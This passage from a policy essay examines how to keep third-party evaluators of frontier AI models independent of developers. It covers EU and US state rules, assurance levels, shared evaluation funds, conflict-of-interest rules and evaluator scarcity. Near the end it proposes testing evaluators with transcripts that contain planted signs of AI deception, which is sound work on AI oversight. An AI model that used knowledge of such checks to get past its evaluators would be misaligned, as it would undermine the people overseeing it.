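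The Code leaves open who counts as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes the AI Office's plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the plan, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July, and some wanted clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may still change. If it adopts the scores, they will be the closest thing to an official test of evaluators' independence, but their effect will depend on whether a low score disqualifies anyone.

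The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The AI Act describes the access they would have only in general terms. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules would specify that this includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and any access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission would then be guaranteed the kind of access that bank supervisors have.

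California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report on third parties' involvement when they release a new frontier model. A developer that truthfully reported no involvement could still comply. New York changed its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely.

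Illinois passed a stricter law in July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by third parties who are competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. This requirement covers more than the company being audited, so it might also exclude an auditor that depends on a competitor. It doesn't obviously cover an auditor's friendships at these companies, hopes of working for them or reliance on them for access. The law also doesn't name a body to decide which auditors qualify, so developers may end up both choosing their auditors and judging their independence.

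Other American states have set rules for evaluators without requiring anyone to use one. California's SB 813 lets organisations be officially designated as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods, and its AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and Virginia is studying the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by federally licensed verifiers, but it had not passed by October 2026.

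Some of these measures reward companies for a favourable verdict. A company that passes verification in Connecticut can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. Such rewards encourage companies to volunteer, but also make lenient verifiers more valuable to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

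A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. Evaluators need some protection, since developers have far more money for lawyers. But if Moore and colleagues are right that most biased auditors sincerely believe their own conclusions, hardly any biased evaluator's conduct would count as willful. Protecting only work that follows set standards of care would give evaluators more reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues propose similar legal protection for researchers and auditors who follow established best practices.

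### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making, instead of one model at a time. Their "AI Assurance Levels", from AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking it and examine more of the organisation.

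AAL-1 matches best practice as of early 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. For the leading developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, which uses more non-public information and relies less on what the company says. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, for both technical and organisational reasons, so the proposal includes research and trial audits to make them possible.

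When a report today says that an outside evaluator "agreed that the risk is low," readers can't tell whether the evaluator checked the company's claims or just accepted them. The assurance levels would fix this, but they mostly describe the evidence, and an auditor with excellent access could still be hoping for a job at the company. Publishing the level next to a separate statement about the auditor's ties would keep readers from mistaking good access for independence.

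Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate principle. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction to observe a cooling-off period. In the summary of their proposal, they don't specify how long that period should last. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. For instance, an audit that assumed a model had no internet access would no longer be valid once the company gave the model access. Financial auditors have less need for such a rule because last year's accounts stay the same.

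The paper's proposed "auditor of auditors", which borrows from the PCAOB, would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to the government's final approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would fill the largest gap in AEF-1. The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would have a professional interest in how strict such a body was. According to the paper, its listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

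### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Several proposals would let developers keep paying for evaluations but not choose their evaluators. In the most detailed plan, by Kalkar and colleagues, one body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would choose an evaluator for each job and pay for the work with compulsory fees it collects from developers in advance. The fees would depend on how much evaluation a company's models need. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

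The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work. Random rechecks are effective even when fairly rare. If the fund repeated one evaluation in five at random, an evaluator that did ten would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Kalkar and colleagues model their compulsory fee on the one that listed companies must by law pay to fund the PCAOB. The precedent is limited because that fee pays for inspecting auditors, and companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Credit ratings are a closer comparison. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain financial products, after agencies had given top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. The final law replaced this with a study, and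 the SEC never adopted the scheme, so the idea has no long record of working in finance.

Voluntary funding can leave an oversight body dependent on its funder. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and it cannot dismiss a board member without the trustees' consent. But the board still needs regular top-ups from Meta to survive. A fund for AI evaluators that relied on voluntary contributions would have the same weakness. Although no single evaluator would fear losing a client, all of them might fear that a big contributor would stop paying.

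The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) accepts some of that risk by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies, and collect fees from developers that opt in. An opt-in system could start sooner than one that needs a new tax-like charge. However, developers with the most to hide are the least likely to join, and a company could threaten to leave after a harsh audit. Requiring membership for government contracts would reduce both problems among developers that want them.

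Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is inspired by TÜV, the German inspection associations that grew out of efforts to prevent steam boiler explosions. It proposes that frontier companies pool money in an assessment fund, started through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum says its members use third-party assessment "where appropriate". If its members also decided when an assessment was appropriate and who should do it, the pool would hide which company paid an evaluator, but the evaluator would still not be independent of the industry.

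Having a third party assign evaluators shifts power to that party. A government could steer work towards evaluators who share its politics, and a fund run by evaluators could steer it towards friends. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, and that a yearly audit of its accounts be published. A lottery among qualified evaluators would leave the administrator less discretion, but it would only work for tasks that several of them can do.

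### Which rules researchers have tested

Regulators have adopted many of these rules because they seem sensible or because another profession had them. The table compares the evidence for each.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A third party assigns the evaluator, a central fund pays, and others recheck the work | Field experiment in Gujarat, which tested these measures together |
| A lottery replaces the client's choice | Records from Italian towns, supported by a small laboratory experiment on choosing auditors |
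| New people take over after some years | Mixed records from company audits |
| Evaluators disclose their ties | Laboratory experiments, some of which found that it made advice worse |
| No shares in the client | Inference from experiments in which other stakes changed people's judgments |
| No other services to the client | Mostly the argument that people shouldn't check their own work |
| A wait of one, two or four years between jobs | Convention |

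The time periods in these rules are largely conventional. American law sets one year for an auditor who takes a senior job at a client, European law sets two, and *PNAS* sets four years for scientists' disclosures. Nobody derived these numbers by measuring how quickly loyalty or hope of a reward fades. The rules are still useful, because a clear rule with an arbitrary number is easier to enforce than a vague one. A ban on owning shares is a small burden when an evaluator can sell them.

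AI evaluation has mostly borrowed rules from the bottom half of the table. AEF-1 relies on disclosure and a ban on owning shares. Assignment by a third party has the best evidence behind it but so far appears only in proposals. This is understandable, because evaluators can adopt a disclosure policy on their own, while assigning evaluators would require legal power or every developer's consent.

### Strict rules and scarce evaluators

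The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier companies' staff. They cite researchers who worry about "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups.

The number of evaluators a rule excludes depends heavily on how widely it applies. Suppose there are 100 qualified evaluators and five frontier companies, and each company has disqualifying ties to a different random 15% of the evaluators. Excluding people with ties to the company under review leaves 85. Also excluding people with ties to its competitors leaves about 44 (100 × 0.85⁵). In a speciality with only six experts, the same rules would leave about five and fewer than three, respectively. A lottery among three people is easy to predict and gives each of them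 a lot of influence.

A strict definition of independence could also weaken the EU's rule. The Code of Practice excuses a developer that searched for a qualified independent evaluator and found none, so each extra condition for independence makes it easier for developers to honestly say they found none. The AI Office could avoid this by scoring evaluators instead of passing or failing them, and by letting a developer use the best available team as long as it reports the score.

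Stricter rules could preserve much of the expertise by giving people with ties a smaller role. The heart specialists' rule lets experts with conflicts of interest speak but not vote. A former Anthropic engineer could similarly explain to an evaluation team how the company's training system works, while others decided what to test and wrote the verdict. Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. both suggest that evaluators who lack a skill form consortia or subcontract to specialists. The engineer could still mislead the team by what they chose to explain, so a smaller role would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

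More evaluators would help most. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their fund on training and on grants for new organisations. They would also adopt proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, where an analyst receives a case with a known answer, sometimes hidden among routine work. An AI evaluator could similarly receive a transcript with planted signs of deception. Regulators would then have a record of how well each evaluator judges, and could admit newcomers who haven't worked for a frontier company. The tests would be less informative about the effect of ties to companies, because an evaluator who catches every planted flaw in an anonymous transcript might still be lenient towards a company they hope to join. To detect this, testers would have to name the company in some transcripts and compare the results.
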